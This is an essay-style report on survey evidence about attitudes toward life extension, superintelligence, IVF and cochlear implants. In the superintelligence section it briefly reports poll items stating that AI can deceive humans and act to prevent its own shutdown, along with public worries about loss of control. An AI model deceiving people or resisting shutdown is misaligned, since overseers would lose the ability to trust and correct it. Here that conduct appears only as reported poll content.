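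In *Longevity*, a study for the Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions, Buder and Biró (2026) surveyed 1,000 people each in Germany, the United States, France, Sweden and Japan. In every country except Japan, people wanted to live longer than the national life expectancy, and the gap was widest in the United States. Japanese respondents wanted to live for fewer years than their national life expectancy. Large majorities in all five countries ranked enjoying life above living long. The samples were representative of people aged 18 to 74, but the study was about healthy ageing in general and barely covered lives far beyond today's limits.

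Musa, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions and Interest in Healthy Longevity Medicine Among Adults in Nigeria*, asked 400 people how willing they would be to accept more years of life, more years of health, or both. On a scale from 1 to 5, Christians averaged 4.39 and Muslims 4.04. Religion did not predict interest in using healthy longevity medical services. Respondents passed the survey to one another through social media, and most were young and well educated, so they do not represent Nigerians in general. Life expectancy in Nigeria is about 55, so extra years there might just mean reaching an age that is ordinary in Japan.

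*Swiss public attitudes to human cryopreservation* (Rodrigues dos Santos, Montazeri and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 249 adults in Switzerland about freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. About 26% agreed that they would live indefinitely in good health if they could, and 24% that they would like another hundred youthful years. The sample was small, and the researchers work for organisations that promote or provide cryopreservation. Respondents ticked whichever statements applied to them, which tends to produce lower figures than yes-or-no questions.

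In FOM's *Увеличение продолжительности жизни* ("Increasing Life Expectancy"), a representative poll of Russians from July 2026, 68% either saw no advantage in living to 120 or 150 or gave no answer. The risks respondents mentioned most often were overpopulation (13%) and illness or frailty (12%).

The table shows how widely the answers vary with the offer and the place.

| Survey | What people could have | Share who wanted it |
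|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, United States | Treatment to live to at least 120, health unspecified | 38% |
| Donner and colleagues, United States, first survey | 120 years or more with a young mind and body | 80% |
| Donner and colleagues, United States, first survey | Unlimited life with a young mind and body | 42% |
| Donner and colleagues, United States, second survey | 120 years or more, health not guaranteed | 57% |
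| Rosenthal and colleagues, Singapore | More than 120 years in optimal health | About 8% |
| Rodrigues dos Santos and colleagues, Switzerland | Unlimited life in good health | 26% |

Pew and the Singapore researchers took the most care to reach a cross-section of the public, and both found that most people did not want to live past 120. It is therefore risky to rely heavily on the 80% figure, although Pew did not promise respondents good health and the Singapore study covered only one city.

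### Reasons to refuse a long life of one's own

Some reasons for refusing life extension concern only the person who would take the treatment. A Christian may hope for heaven or want to leave the time of death to God. Musa and colleagues cite writers who associate Islam with an emphasis on divine will in life and health, which could make Muslims wary of altering how they age. But Musa and colleagues warn against contrasting the two religions sharply, since both teach that God gives life and both value bodily health.

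*Who Wants to Live Forever?* also describes a survey of about 600 Australians by Partridge, Lucke and colleagues (2011), in which 39% thought life-extending pills would do them more harm than good. The two strongest predictors of refusing were expecting such harm and feeling that the technology was unnatural.

The English philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known argument that endless life would be bad even for someone in perfect health. His essay "The Makropulos Case" (1973) is named after a Karel Čapek play whose heroine, Elina Makropulos, has used an elixir to remain 42 for three hundred years. She has become bored, cold and indifferent to everything, and she eventually refuses another dose and dies.

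Williams distinguished two kinds of desire. A *conditional* desire matters only if a person is going to be alive anyway, such as the desire not to be hungry tomorrow. A *categorical* desire gives a person a reason to go on living, such as the desire to finish a book or see a child grow up. Williams thought that death is bad for people who still have categorical desires, because it prevents them from getting what they want. But he also thought that an endless life would eventually use these desires up.

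His argument is a dilemma. If Elina's character stays the same, then eventually everything that could matter to a woman of that character will have happened to her, and she will be bored. If her character keeps changing so that new things interest her, she may escape boredom, but the original Elina has little reason to want that future. It will satisfy the desires of someone she would hardly recognise, and her own reasons for wanting to survive will have disappeared.

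The American philosopher John Martin Fischer replied in "Why Immortality Is Not So Bad" (1994). He accepts that some pleasures exhaust themselves. A person who climbs a mountain only to prove they can need not climb it again. Other pleasures, such as good food, sex, music and prayer, are repeatable, and people do not tire of them for good as long as they leave enough time between them. Fischer also thinks Williams sets too high a standard, since ordinary lives are worth living despite a good deal of boredom. People also already expect their characters to change between twenty and seventy, and this seldom stops them from wanting to reach seventy.

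Fischer's account of repeatable pleasures fits what people say they would do with more time. In the Nuremberg study, respondents mainly wanted extra healthy years for leisure, travel, family and friends, and only 9% of Germans and 13% of Americans were interested in working longer. Nobody has lived long enough to test whether such pleasures would last for ten thousand years.

Williams's argument is weakest against the treatments in these surveys. Elina was bored after three hundred years, but it doesn't follow that 150 would be too many, or that everyone would tire as quickly as she did. People could also give up an injection that only stops ageing, as Elina gave up her elixir. This is close to Davis's answer about the music festival.

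### Objections to anyone living that long

Unlike Williams's argument, which only gives Tomas a reason to hesitate, some objections give other people a reason to stop him. Two-thirds of the Americans Pew surveyed thought that longer lives would strain natural resources, and the same share expected only the wealthy to get the treatments. In 2010 Pope Benedict XVI warned that endless life on earth "would be no paradise", partly because humanity would grow extremely old and leave no room for the young.

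In the Pew survey, 71% of those who thought the treatments would be good for society wanted them for themselves, compared with 13% of those who thought they would be bad for society. Some people may refuse because they fear the effects on society, while others may dislike the idea first and then find social reasons against it.

The philosopher John Harris argues that we have a duty to extend life as far as we can. As Savulescu (2025) summarises the argument in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, saving a life only delays a death, so anyone who accepts a duty to save lives should accept an equal duty to extend them, even indefinitely. If the world became too crowded, Harris would rather limit births than lifespans. But he also holds that a life has value because the person living it values it, so the duty is best understood as a duty to offer treatment.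 It would not oblige Henry, who wants a life of the usual length, to accept.

Limiting births would mean that fewer people ever lived. In a survey not yet published, Savulescu, Brian Earp and their colleagues asked 198 members of the British public to weigh this against longer lives by choosing between imaginary future worlds with different populations and lifespans.

| Fewer people, longer lives | More people, shorter lives | Share choosing fewer people |
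|---|---|---|
| 2 million living 100 years | 64 million living 75 years | 69% |
| 2 million living 200 years | 64 million living 100 years | 52% |
| 2 million living 200 years | 8 million living 150 years | 36% |

In the first choice, most people preferred the smaller population, even though the larger one would live 4.8 billion years in total, 24 times as many. In the last choice, most preferred the larger population, although it would live only three times as many years as the smaller one. They seem to have cared a lot about everyone reaching 100 and much less about going from 150 to 200. The middle result is too close to an even split to show a preference in a sample of this size. Participants were also choosing between whole worlds, so their answers don't show how long they wanted to live themselves, and some may have chosen the small populations because they thought the planet was too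 crowded.

It is harder to establish how many people want nobody to have a very long life. In Pew's survey, 79% agreed that "everyone should be able to get these treatments if they want them". Since 56% would refuse the treatments themselves, at least 35% of the sample must have been in both groups. By the same arithmetic, at least 30% thought the treatments would be bad for society but should still be available to everyone who wanted them. Some of these people may have meant only that a treatment should not be reserved for the rich. But the Australian survey found a similar gap, with 65% supporting research into life extension and about 35% willing to use the results.

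In the Swiss survey, only 16% thought that cryopreservation should be illegal, close to the 15 in the invented population of 100 who wanted nobody to have the treatment. When asked to choose between describing it as a personal decision and as a violation of common decency, 87% chose a personal decision. People may be less tolerant of a treatment for ageing, though, because those who received it would compete with others for jobs and houses, unlike people whose bodies are frozen.

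Pew's figures also imply that at least 24% of Americans would refuse treatment themselves but expect most other people to want it. These people have the most reason to fear that refusing would become impractical. Pew did not ask whether they would still want everyone to have access if that happened.

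## Superintelligence: what polls and interviews say people want

Pollsters ask about superintelligence mainly as a decision for a whole society, since nobody could easily opt out of one that others had built. Their surveys tend to mix three questions: whether anyone should build superintelligence, what people hope to get from AI, and who should decide. The same person might hope that AI will cure Alzheimer's disease, oppose building anything cleverer than people, and trust neither companies nor politicians to decide. Many surveys also mention only "AI", which to most respondents probably means something like a chatbot, so their results are only loosely relevant to superintelligence.

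### Whether anyone should build it

In the autumn of 2025, the communications firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults online for *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence until it is safe, sponsored the poll. The firm defined "superhuman AI" for respondents as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", and told them that supporters expect "enormous benefits" and critics warn of "extreme risks". It asked similar questions about "expert-level AI", which would perform as well as skilled professionals across a wide range of tasks.

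| Respondents' view of how development should go | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 17% | 30% |
| Only after confirming that people can control it and make it safe | 40% | 34% |
| Ambiguous | 22% | 16% |
| Through normal business processes, or as quickly as possible | 17% | 16% |

The Future of Life Institute, which sponsored the poll, leads its summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), with the 64% who chose one of the first two answers about superhuman AI. Its press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), reports that the 64% think superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe, but does not mention that nearly half of them had said never. In the same release, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, says that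 "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone except the 5% who wanted development as quickly as possible, including the roughly 11% who were content with normal business processes and the 16% whose views were ambiguous.

In the poll, 64% of Americans did not want anyone to build superintelligence yet, but 70% had not ruled it out for good. These figures overlap because 34% opposed building it only until it is safe. If researchers convinced everyone that they could control a superintelligence, that group would have what it asked for, and only the 30% who never want it built would still be opposed.

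The two answers may differ less in practice. Demanding certainty amounts to saying never, since nobody can be certain about a system more capable than any before it. Some of the 30% may have said never only because they think nobody could control such a system, a factual belief that evidence could change. Others would object even to a superintelligence that did exactly as it was told, and the question does not separate the two groups.

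Bryson Gillette also asked people about six reasons against developing superhuman AI, and between 61% and 66% thought each was a good reason. Proof that the systems could be controlled would address three of them: loss of control, self-improvement beyond human intervention, and human extinction. It would not address the concentration of power in whoever creates the technology (65%), the replacement of human decision-making (65%) or the transformation of human society and values (61%). A superintelligence that reliably obeyed one company could make the concentration of power worse. The six scores are so close, however, that many respondents may have been expressing general unease rather than weighing each reason.

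People may also have been rejecting what they expected to happen. Around half thought companies would develop advanced AI quickly and with minimal safeguards. Pollsters could test this with an experiment like the one that guaranteed good health to people asked about long life. They would ask half the sample to suppose that the system was safe and that nobody could use it to seize power, then see how many still said never.

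### How the answers changed with the question

Pollsters returned to the subject in September 2026, after a series of warnings about AI agents acting on their own. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave respondents four options for what American companies should do. Of the respondents, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a similar main result, that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

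*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on a poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. In the poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly. The 64% happens to match the figure from 2025, but someone can think AI is developing too fast without wanting it to stop, or without having any view on superintelligence.

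In another poll, Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything. Mousicos (2026) reports in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. In an earlier YouGov survey, 63% of voters agreed that regulation should actively prevent superintelligence, according to PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI*.

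| Poll | Position | Share who took it |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, earlier survey | Regulation should actively prevent superintelligence | 63% |
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | Never develop superhuman AI | 30% |
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | Never develop it, or only once it is safe | 64% |
| Bryson Gillette, September 2026 | Oppose companies building superintelligent AI | 58% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety | 30% |
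| AP-NORC, September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 64% |

Taken together, the polls in this table suggest that very few Americans want faster development, about three in ten pick the most restrictive answer when they can choose a milder one, and a large middle group wants development to be slower or to wait for evidence of safety. The polls don't establish a trend, such as a fall in opposition from 64% to 58% over a year. The two Bryson Gillette polls sampled different groups and asked different questions, and some of the 58% may object to companies in particular.

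The middle group's views may not be very firm, since some people apparently agree with any policy that sounds reasonable in a questionnaire. In the 2025 poll, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause, so at least 37% supported both. These could be stages of a single plan. Among respondents who worked in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development and an even larger share supported heavy regulation, so at least a few must have supported both, which is harder to explain.

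Bryson Gillette tested respondents on what AI could already do. Among high scorers, 72% either opposed superhuman AI altogether or wanted it delayed until it was safe, compared with 49% of low scorers. This is limited evidence about reflective endorsement, the approval people would give if they knew more, because the test partly measured existing attitudes to AI. Two of the facts on it were that AI can deceive humans and that it can act to prevent its own shutdown, and people who already found AI alarming would have been more likely to get these right. Self-described experts and daily AI users were more open to unrestricted development.

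### What people hope to get from AI

Respondents to these polls agree much more about what they hope AI will do than about AI policy. Bryson Gillette found that 83% of Americans thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI, 75% said the same of education and healthcare for everyone regardless of location or income, and 70% said so of faster economic growth. For superhuman AI, the most popular reasons were solving major scientific challenges (67%) and creating abundance (66%). CBS News also found optimism about scientific advances and worry about jobs.

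One item on the superhuman list was "ending disease, aging, and death". 58% thought this a good reason, 25 points fewer than for curing diseases, and 22% thought it a bad one, compared with 8% for curing diseases. Among the people who knew most about AI, the drop in support was larger, from 91% to 55%. The prospect of ending ageing and death seems to explain most of the drop, which fits the life-extension surveys. Unease about superhuman AI itself could explain part of it, but support for competing with other countries, which was on both lists, was almost the same on each (60% and 59%).

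The hope of competing with other countries is hard to count as common ground. Everyone can benefit from a cure for cancer, but if Americans and Chinese people both hope that AI will put their own country ahead, at least one group will be disappointed. Americans are also divided, with slightly under half telling AP-NORC that it was highly important for the government to compete with China on AI. Republicans considered it more important than Democrats did.

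People also want AI for some parts of life and not for others. Pew Research Center (2025) found that most Americans were open to AI helping with everyday tasks, and that they were more receptive to it in weather forecasting and drug development than in personal matters. Most did not support a role for it in religion or matchmaking. Many more expected it to weaken creative thinking and meaningful relationships than to improve them. These views are compatible with wanting cures, since a Catholic like Agnes could want a human priest and still gladly take a drug that AI had designed.

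These ratings are weak evidence because people can approve of a benefit without giving anything up for it. In the poll in which 66% thought abundance was a good reason to build superhuman AI, 66% also thought possible extinction was a good reason not to. The poll does not show how much risk people would accept for a given amount of abundance.

### Religious leaders and the call for a prohibition

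The Future of Life Institute released its poll alongside a statement that hundreds of public figures had signed. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton signed it, as did Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. Religious signatories included Paolo Benanti, who advises the papacy on AI, and the American evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim.

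The two evangelicals gave different reasons. Kim warned against racing to build superintelligence "without clear and morally informed parameters", which leaves room for approval later if someone set the right limits. Moore called the creation of superintelligent machines immoral and completely unnecessary as well as dangerous, so a proof of safety would answer only one of Moore's objections. Neither opposed AI in general, since Kim hoped it would relieve suffering and Moore wanted rapid work on AI tools that cure diseases.

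A conditional statement can attract people who would disagree about what to do once its conditions were met. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also signed, said the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Moore's reasons point towards something much closer to a ban. The coalition's breadth is therefore good evidence that its members agree about what should happen now, but weaker evidence that they want the same future.

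It is hard to say how far ordinary believers share these views. Bryson Gillette's published breakdowns cover party, sex, age, income, education and knowledge of AI, but not religion. Findings on religion and life extension are mixed, which is a reason not to guess believers' views from a few leaders' statements.

A 2026 University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of Americans comes closer to testing for religious or moral objections, although it asked about AI in general. In the survey, 49.5% disagreed with the claim that creating AI would be wrong whatever the benefits, and 46.2% disagreed with the claim that humanity should not have the power to create it. The researchers describe the public as divided, with a slight preference for pursuing the benefits. More respondents agreed that AI in science and technology would allow humanity to push beyond its current limits (65.9%) than agreed that it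 would let people control nature in ways they shouldn't (39.7%).

### Who should decide

The statement calls for "strong public buy-in" but does not specify which public must agree or how strongly. Most Americans do agree that the leaders of AI companies should not be left in charge. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in these leaders, and 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

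People agree less about the alternative. Respondents to the 2025 Bryson Gillette poll ranked international scientific organisations first, national regulators close behind, and the companies fourth, though those who knew least about AI put the companies first. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, voters could choose only between Congress and the tech industry, not scientific organisations, and were divided overall. Men and people over 65 leaned towards Congress, while women and younger voters leaned towards the industry.

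About four in ten Americans told AP-NORC that they trusted neither party on AI. In a Fox News (2026) poll, voters split almost evenly on whether the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries (51%) or act independently (49%). Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, and six in ten Republicans favoured acting independently.

This means people can agree on "human control" of AI and still disagree about who should have it. About eight in ten Americans told AP-NORC that it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 86% of likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. But someone has to control the switch, and a Republican who wants America to act alone may not want that to be an international body. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more worried about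 people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more worried about AI agents doing so by themselves.

### Why some countries are more hopeful than others

Most of these figures are American, and Americans are unusually gloomy about AI. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026), published in September, gives Gallup's results from 37 countries, the first part of a study with Microsoft that will cover 140. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that positive feelings outnumbered negative ones in 34 of the 37. In 25 countries, most of the people who had heard of AI expected it to improve their daily lives, and in 18 most expected it to be good for their country. The three countries where positive feelings did not outnumber negative ones were the United States, Egypt and Palestine, according to *Americans Fear AI Will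 Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026).

Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) reports that across 25 countries, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, while 16% were more excited than concerned. The largest group, 42%, felt both equally. Someone who is both hopeful and worried can easily be counted as an optimist in one survey and as undecided in another.

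Many people see benefits in AI and are also nervous about it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of data on AI, reports that in 2025 59% of people across the countries surveyed thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55% a year earlier. Since 52% said the products made them nervous, at least 11% must have said both. In a poll of 15 rich and emerging countries by the research firm Public First, covered by GZERO Media (2026), AI ranked above migration, energy security and geopolitical rivalry among people's concerns.

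The regional pattern is fairly consistent. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) covers 32 countries and finds people more positive in Asia and Latin America and more nervous in Europe and North America. Gallup calls its version of this pattern the "Paradox of the Worried West", because the Netherlands, Canada, the United Kingdom, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta all rank near the top for worry. Some of these countries are also among those whose values have moved furthest towards personal freedom, which could suggest that values explain the worry.

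Income would explain much of the same pattern, since someone with a comfortable office job has more to lose from automation than someone hoping for a doctor or a decent school. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports on a newer Pew survey, also of 37 countries, in which concern was especially widespread in high-income countries. *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* (Southern, 2026) notes that people in high-income countries were also more likely than those in middle-income ones to expect job losses.

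But income cannot be the whole explanation. South Korea is rich, and only 16% of its people were mainly concerned in Pew's 2025 survey, the lowest share of any country. Brazil is much poorer, and about half of its people were mainly concerned, as in the United States, Italy, Australia and Greece. Brazil also fits badly with the idea that this concern is Western, unless one counts Brazil as Western.

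Use of AI is another possible explanation. In the Gallup study, people who used AI more tended to trust it more and feel better about it. Diego-Rosell told Gault that Gallup does not know which causes which. Using AI may reassure people, or people who already trust it may be more willing to use it. The study also measured only trust in AI to give accurate information, and someone can rely on a chatbot for train times and still fear what later AI systems will do. In the United States, use seems to make little difference to whether people worry about AI. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that half of all Americans were worried about AI, compared with 48% of those who used it every day.

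Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, interviewed 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries about their hopes for AI. Claude conducted the interviews and sorted the answers into categories. Few surveys reach so many countries, and interviews let people describe hopes that a pollster might not think to list. But everyone interviewed had already chosen to use Claude, so the study missed people who avoid AI on principle. Users may also be more polite about AI when an AI is asking the questions, and any bias in how Claude understands people could affect both the interviews and the sorting. Despite the large sample, the results describe Claude users rather than the general populations of those countries, so surveys like this can't establish on their own what people want.

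Trust in government may matter more. In Singapore 58% of people felt anxious about AI, but 81% trusted their government to regulate it responsibly, compared with a global average of 54%, according to the accountancy body ISCA. Many Americans lack that trust. Diego-Rosell suggested to Gault that Egyptians and Palestinians might be carrying over worry and stress from the rest of their lives, which has little to do with AI or values.

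American party politics is another reason to doubt that basic values explain most of the disagreement about AI. In late 2024, Rutgers found that 56% of Democrats had confidence in AI to act in the public interest, compared with 45% of Republicans. By September 2026, AP-NORC found that Democrats were more worried than Republicans, with about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans saying AI was developing too fast. The comparison is rough because the polls asked different questions. Still, the party in the White House had changed between the two polls, while people's basic values seldom change much in two years.

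None of these surveys separates the effect of values from the effects of income, AI use and trust. Researchers would need to compare people with similar incomes, experience of AI and trust in their governments, and see whether differences in their values still predicted their views of AI. Country averages would be poor evidence for this, because views of science and technology vary much more within countries than between them. Most of the disagreement about AI is therefore probably among people who live under the same government.

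### Disagreement about ends, or about risk and control

On present evidence, people disagree mainly about how dangerous superintelligence would be, how fast to develop it and who should control it. The most widely supported hopes, such as cures and better schooling, are popular on both sides. Johnnie Moore and the AI companies, for example, both want AI to cure diseases. Much of the disagreement is in belief, and better evidence about safety could in principle reduce it.

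There are reasons not to take this too far. In the 2025 poll, 30% of Americans said never, and some of them would presumably refuse even a safe superintelligence. Support also weakens when the goal is to change what human beings are. Only 53% thought that expanding human capabilities and consciousness was a good reason to build superhuman AI, and 23% thought it was a bad one. Tomas might consider it the best reason on the list, while Henry, who wants ordinary life to go on, might consider it the worst.

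The last reason is that the pollsters mostly asked about things that nearly everyone lacks or fears losing. People who are short of health and money can agree on wanting more of both but have quite different plans for what comes afterwards, so they may stop agreeing once they have enough. A superintelligence that expanded human capabilities for Tomas might also leave Henry with no ordinary life to return to, so Henry's wish that nobody build it would again be partly a wish about his own life.

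## IVF and cochlear implants: disputed technologies after adoption

Nobody has yet lived with a superintelligence or a treatment that stops ageing, so polls about them can record only present endorsement. Some people also objected on principle to in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and the cochlear implant when these were new, but people have now lived with both for decades. In IVF, doctors fertilise eggs in a laboratory and place one or more of the embryos in a woman's womb. A cochlear implant is an electronic device that gives deaf people a sense of sound.

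### Opinion on IVF since 1969

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived through IVF, was born in England on 25 July 1978. On one popular account, her birth turned public horror into approval. According to Reason's *From Yuck to Yippee*, most Americans in a 1969 Harris poll thought producing test-tube babies was "against God's will", and in the 1970s Congress considered outlawing IVF research. Soon after the birth, 60% of Americans in a Gallup poll approved of IVF.

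Kiefer (2003), in *Gallup Brain*, describes the second poll. Gallup telephoned 2,684 adults between 4 and 7 August 1978, and 93% had heard about the baby. Asked whether they opposed IVF because it was "not natural" or favoured it because it would help couples who could not otherwise have a child, 60% favoured it and 28% opposed it. Fifty-three per cent said they would use IVF if they wanted a child and could not otherwise have one, and 36% said they would not.

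These two polls don't show that anybody changed their mind. Someone might think IVF went against God's will and still favour it when an interviewer mentioned childless couples. Center for Genetics and Society's *Happy Birthday Louise* disputes the popular account, arguing that the first reaction to the birth was already joy and that people facing opposition to cloning and "designer babies" have tried to rewrite the history. The popular account helps them because if horror at IVF vanished as soon as a healthy baby appeared, horror at the next technology might vanish too. Gallup also polled people less than two weeks after the birth, when they knew IVF as a news story about one child.

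Australian polls are better evidence because interviewers repeated the same question for twenty years. *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology* (Kovacs, Morgan and colleagues, 2003) reports 14 surveys of about 1,000 people each, in which interviewers asked whether people approved of "the test-tube baby method or IVF program" for helping married couples who could not have children. In July 1981, 77% approved. Approval fell by eight points the following year, which Kovacs and colleagues suggest may reflect bad publicity about matters such as discarding spare embryos. By 2001 it had reached 86%. Most Australians therefore approved of IVF almost from the start, and approval was about nine points higher after two decades of experience with it.

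The newest large American polls are from 2024. In Gallup's *Americans Back IVF; Divide on Morality of Destroying Embryos*, 82% of respondents called IVF morally acceptable and 10% called it morally wrong. In Pew Research Center's *Americans overwhelmingly say access to IVF is a good thing*, a survey of 8,709 adults, 70% said access to IVF was a good thing, 8% said it was bad and 22% were unsure.

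| Poll | What people judged | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, United States, 1978 | IVF as a help to childless couples, or as "not natural" | 60% |
| Kovacs and colleagues, Australia, 1981 | IVF for married couples who cannot have children | 77% |
| Kovacs and colleagues, Australia, 2001 | The same | 86% |
| Pew Research Center, United States, 2024 | Whether access to IVF is a good thing | 70% |
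| Gallup, United States, 2024 | Whether IVF is morally acceptable | 82% |

The American survey questions differ too much to measure a rise in approval, although outright opposition seems to have fallen from 28% to about 10%. Approval of a familiar technology can also fall. In Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors*, published in 2026, a record low of 83% of Americans found birth control morally acceptable, down from 90% two years earlier. Gallup did not ask about IVF that year.

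### What the churches object to

The main Catholic statement on IVF is the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith's *Instruction on Respect for Human Life in its Origin* (1987), usually called *Donum Vitae*. The Congregation, the Vatican office responsible for doctrine, held that people must treat an embryo as a person from conception. It therefore condemned the usual practice of IVF, in which clinics destroy embryos.

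The Congregation also rejected IVF in the "simple case", in which a married couple use their own egg and sperm and nobody destroys an embryo. In its view, a child should come from the sexual union of husband and wife, and conception in a laboratory gives doctors a power over the child's origin that conflicts with the equality of parents and children. It did not object to artificial methods as such, and it allowed treatments that help intercourse lead to conception. A clinic could meet the objection about embryos by making only as many as it implanted, but no improvement could resolve the other objection, because IVF always involves conception outside the body.

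Later Catholic leaders have kept to this position. St. Gabriel Carlisle's *Dignitatis Personae* quotes a later Vatican instruction that put embryo loss above 80% even in the most advanced clinics. In *IVF Destroys Human Life, Bishops Urge Ethical Alternatives*, the U.S. Conference of Catholic Bishops opposed President Trump's 2025 order to make IVF cheaper and more available, but insisted that people born through it have no less dignity than anyone else. *Pope Leo XIV warns no doctor should ever ‘decide on the life’* (Cardiel, 2026) reports that the pope told an audience in June that no doctor should use laboratory algorithms to decide whether an embryo lives.

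Southern Baptists, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, took a narrower position in June 2024. In *On the Ethical Realities of Reproductive Technologies*, delegates to the Southern Baptist Convention objected to freezing and destroying surplus embryos and to choosing between embryos on genetic grounds. They cited estimates that between 1 million and 1.5 million embryos were frozen in the United States. They asked members to use only methods consistent with an embryo's right to life, and governments to restrain practices that were not.

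Several news outlets reported that the Baptists had voted against IVF itself. Adam Groza, who heads a Baptist seminary, replied in the Biblical Recorder that the resolution did not call for an end to IVF. A couple who implanted every embryo they created could arguably comply with it. But Earls's *Americans OK with IVF, divided over embryo destruction* reports that Andrew Walker, who co-wrote the resolution, also objects to conception outside the body. His view is therefore closer to the Vatican's.

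Neither church is simply expressing a preference about how its neighbours live. If an embryo is a person, a couple using IVF are making decisions about somebody else's life as well as their own. Dworkin's rule that society should count only personal preferences does not settle this dispute, because the two sides disagree about who is a person.

### How far members agree with their churches

Most American Catholics disagree with their church about IVF. In Pew Research Center's *Most U.S. Catholics Say They Want the Church To Be ‘More Inclusive’* (2025), a survey of 1,787 Catholics, 83% thought the church should allow couples to use it, as did 71% of those who attended Mass every week. *The reception of the Instruction Donum vitae* describes a similar disagreement among early readers of the instruction, many of whom accepted its teaching on embryos and donors but could not accept its ban on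 IVF between husband and wife.

White evangelicals, the group that includes most Southern Baptists, are nearly as favourable. In 2024, 63% told Pew that access to IVF was a good thing. More surprisingly, so did 59% of people who felt strongly that an embryo is "a person with rights". Some may have pictured IVF without discarded embryos, or may never have connected IVF with their beliefs about embryos. Walker blames churches for not teaching people to apply their beliefs consistently.

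Alabama's politicians faced this conflict in February 2024, when the state's supreme court ruled that embryos counted as children under state law and clinics stopped offering IVF for fear of liability. Within weeks the state passed a law exempting clinics from prosecution, which allowed them to resume treatment. It had been easy to believe that embryos are children and still support IVF, but that belief became much harder to act on once doing so meant losing treatment that people relied on.

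In November 2025, pollsters for the Catholic broadcaster EWTN asked 1,000 Catholic voters about access to IVF, told them what the church objects to and why, and then asked again. Support fell from 53.5% to 44.5%, and opposition rose from 18.8% to 24.1%. Catholic News Agency's *Poll* calls this a 14-point shift, but that figure adds the fall in support to the rise in opposition. These results are weak evidence about reflective endorsement, because respondents heard only one side and had no time to think. Even after the explanation, supporters outnumbered opponents by nearly two to one.

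These polls measured approval of IVF, not how many Catholics or Baptists had used it. About 2% of American births involve IVF, according to Earls, and some of the parents belong to churches that object to it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reports that Daniel Taylor, a Baptist deacon, asked delegates to soften the 2024 resolution. Taylor, whose godson was conceived through IVF, told them he was grateful to God for the procedure.

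### Did values change, or did feared harms fail to appear?

According to Kiefer, doctors in 1978 still debated whether IVF could produce a normal baby. By 2003 more than a million people had been born through IVF, which left that fear with little support. By 2024 Americans had largely stopped worrying about it, but they were still divided over the loss of embryos, which did happen on a large scale. In a Gallup poll that year, 49% said destroying embryos created through IVF was morally acceptable and 43% said it was wrong. At least part of the approval of IVF therefore seems to come from better information rather than a change in values.

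For other uses of the technology, values probably did change. Between 1993 and 2000, Australians' approval of single women using donor sperm rose from 18% to 38%, and their approval of lesbian women using it rose from 7% to 31%. New medical evidence is unlikely to explain these increases, since the disagreement was mainly about what a family should be.

Polls on donating spare embryos to other couples show a third possibility, that a population's retrospective endorsement can grow even if none of the original opponents change their minds. Approval rose from 45% in 1982 to 65% in 1993, while disapproval stayed at 30% and the undecided share fell from 25% to 5%. The simplest explanation is that undecided people came to approve and few opponents were persuaded. But each survey used a new sample, so some of the rise may have come from younger people replacing older ones.

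### Cochlear implants and Deaf communities

A cochlear implant picks up sound with a microphone, converts it into electrical signals, and sends them through electrodes to the auditory nerve. Recipients need extensive therapy to learn to use those signals. Lantos, in *Ethics for the Pediatrician*, reports that about 219,000 people had implants by the end of 2010, including 28,400 American children.

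Many people who share a sign language and its culture write "Deaf" with a capital letter, to distinguish membership of a community from a medical condition. In the early twentieth century, many schools banned signing and taught deaf children to speak and lip-read, although only about a third of English sounds can be recognised on a speaker's lips. Lantos thinks this history helps explain why many Deaf people saw the cochlear implant as another attempt to replace sign language with speech.

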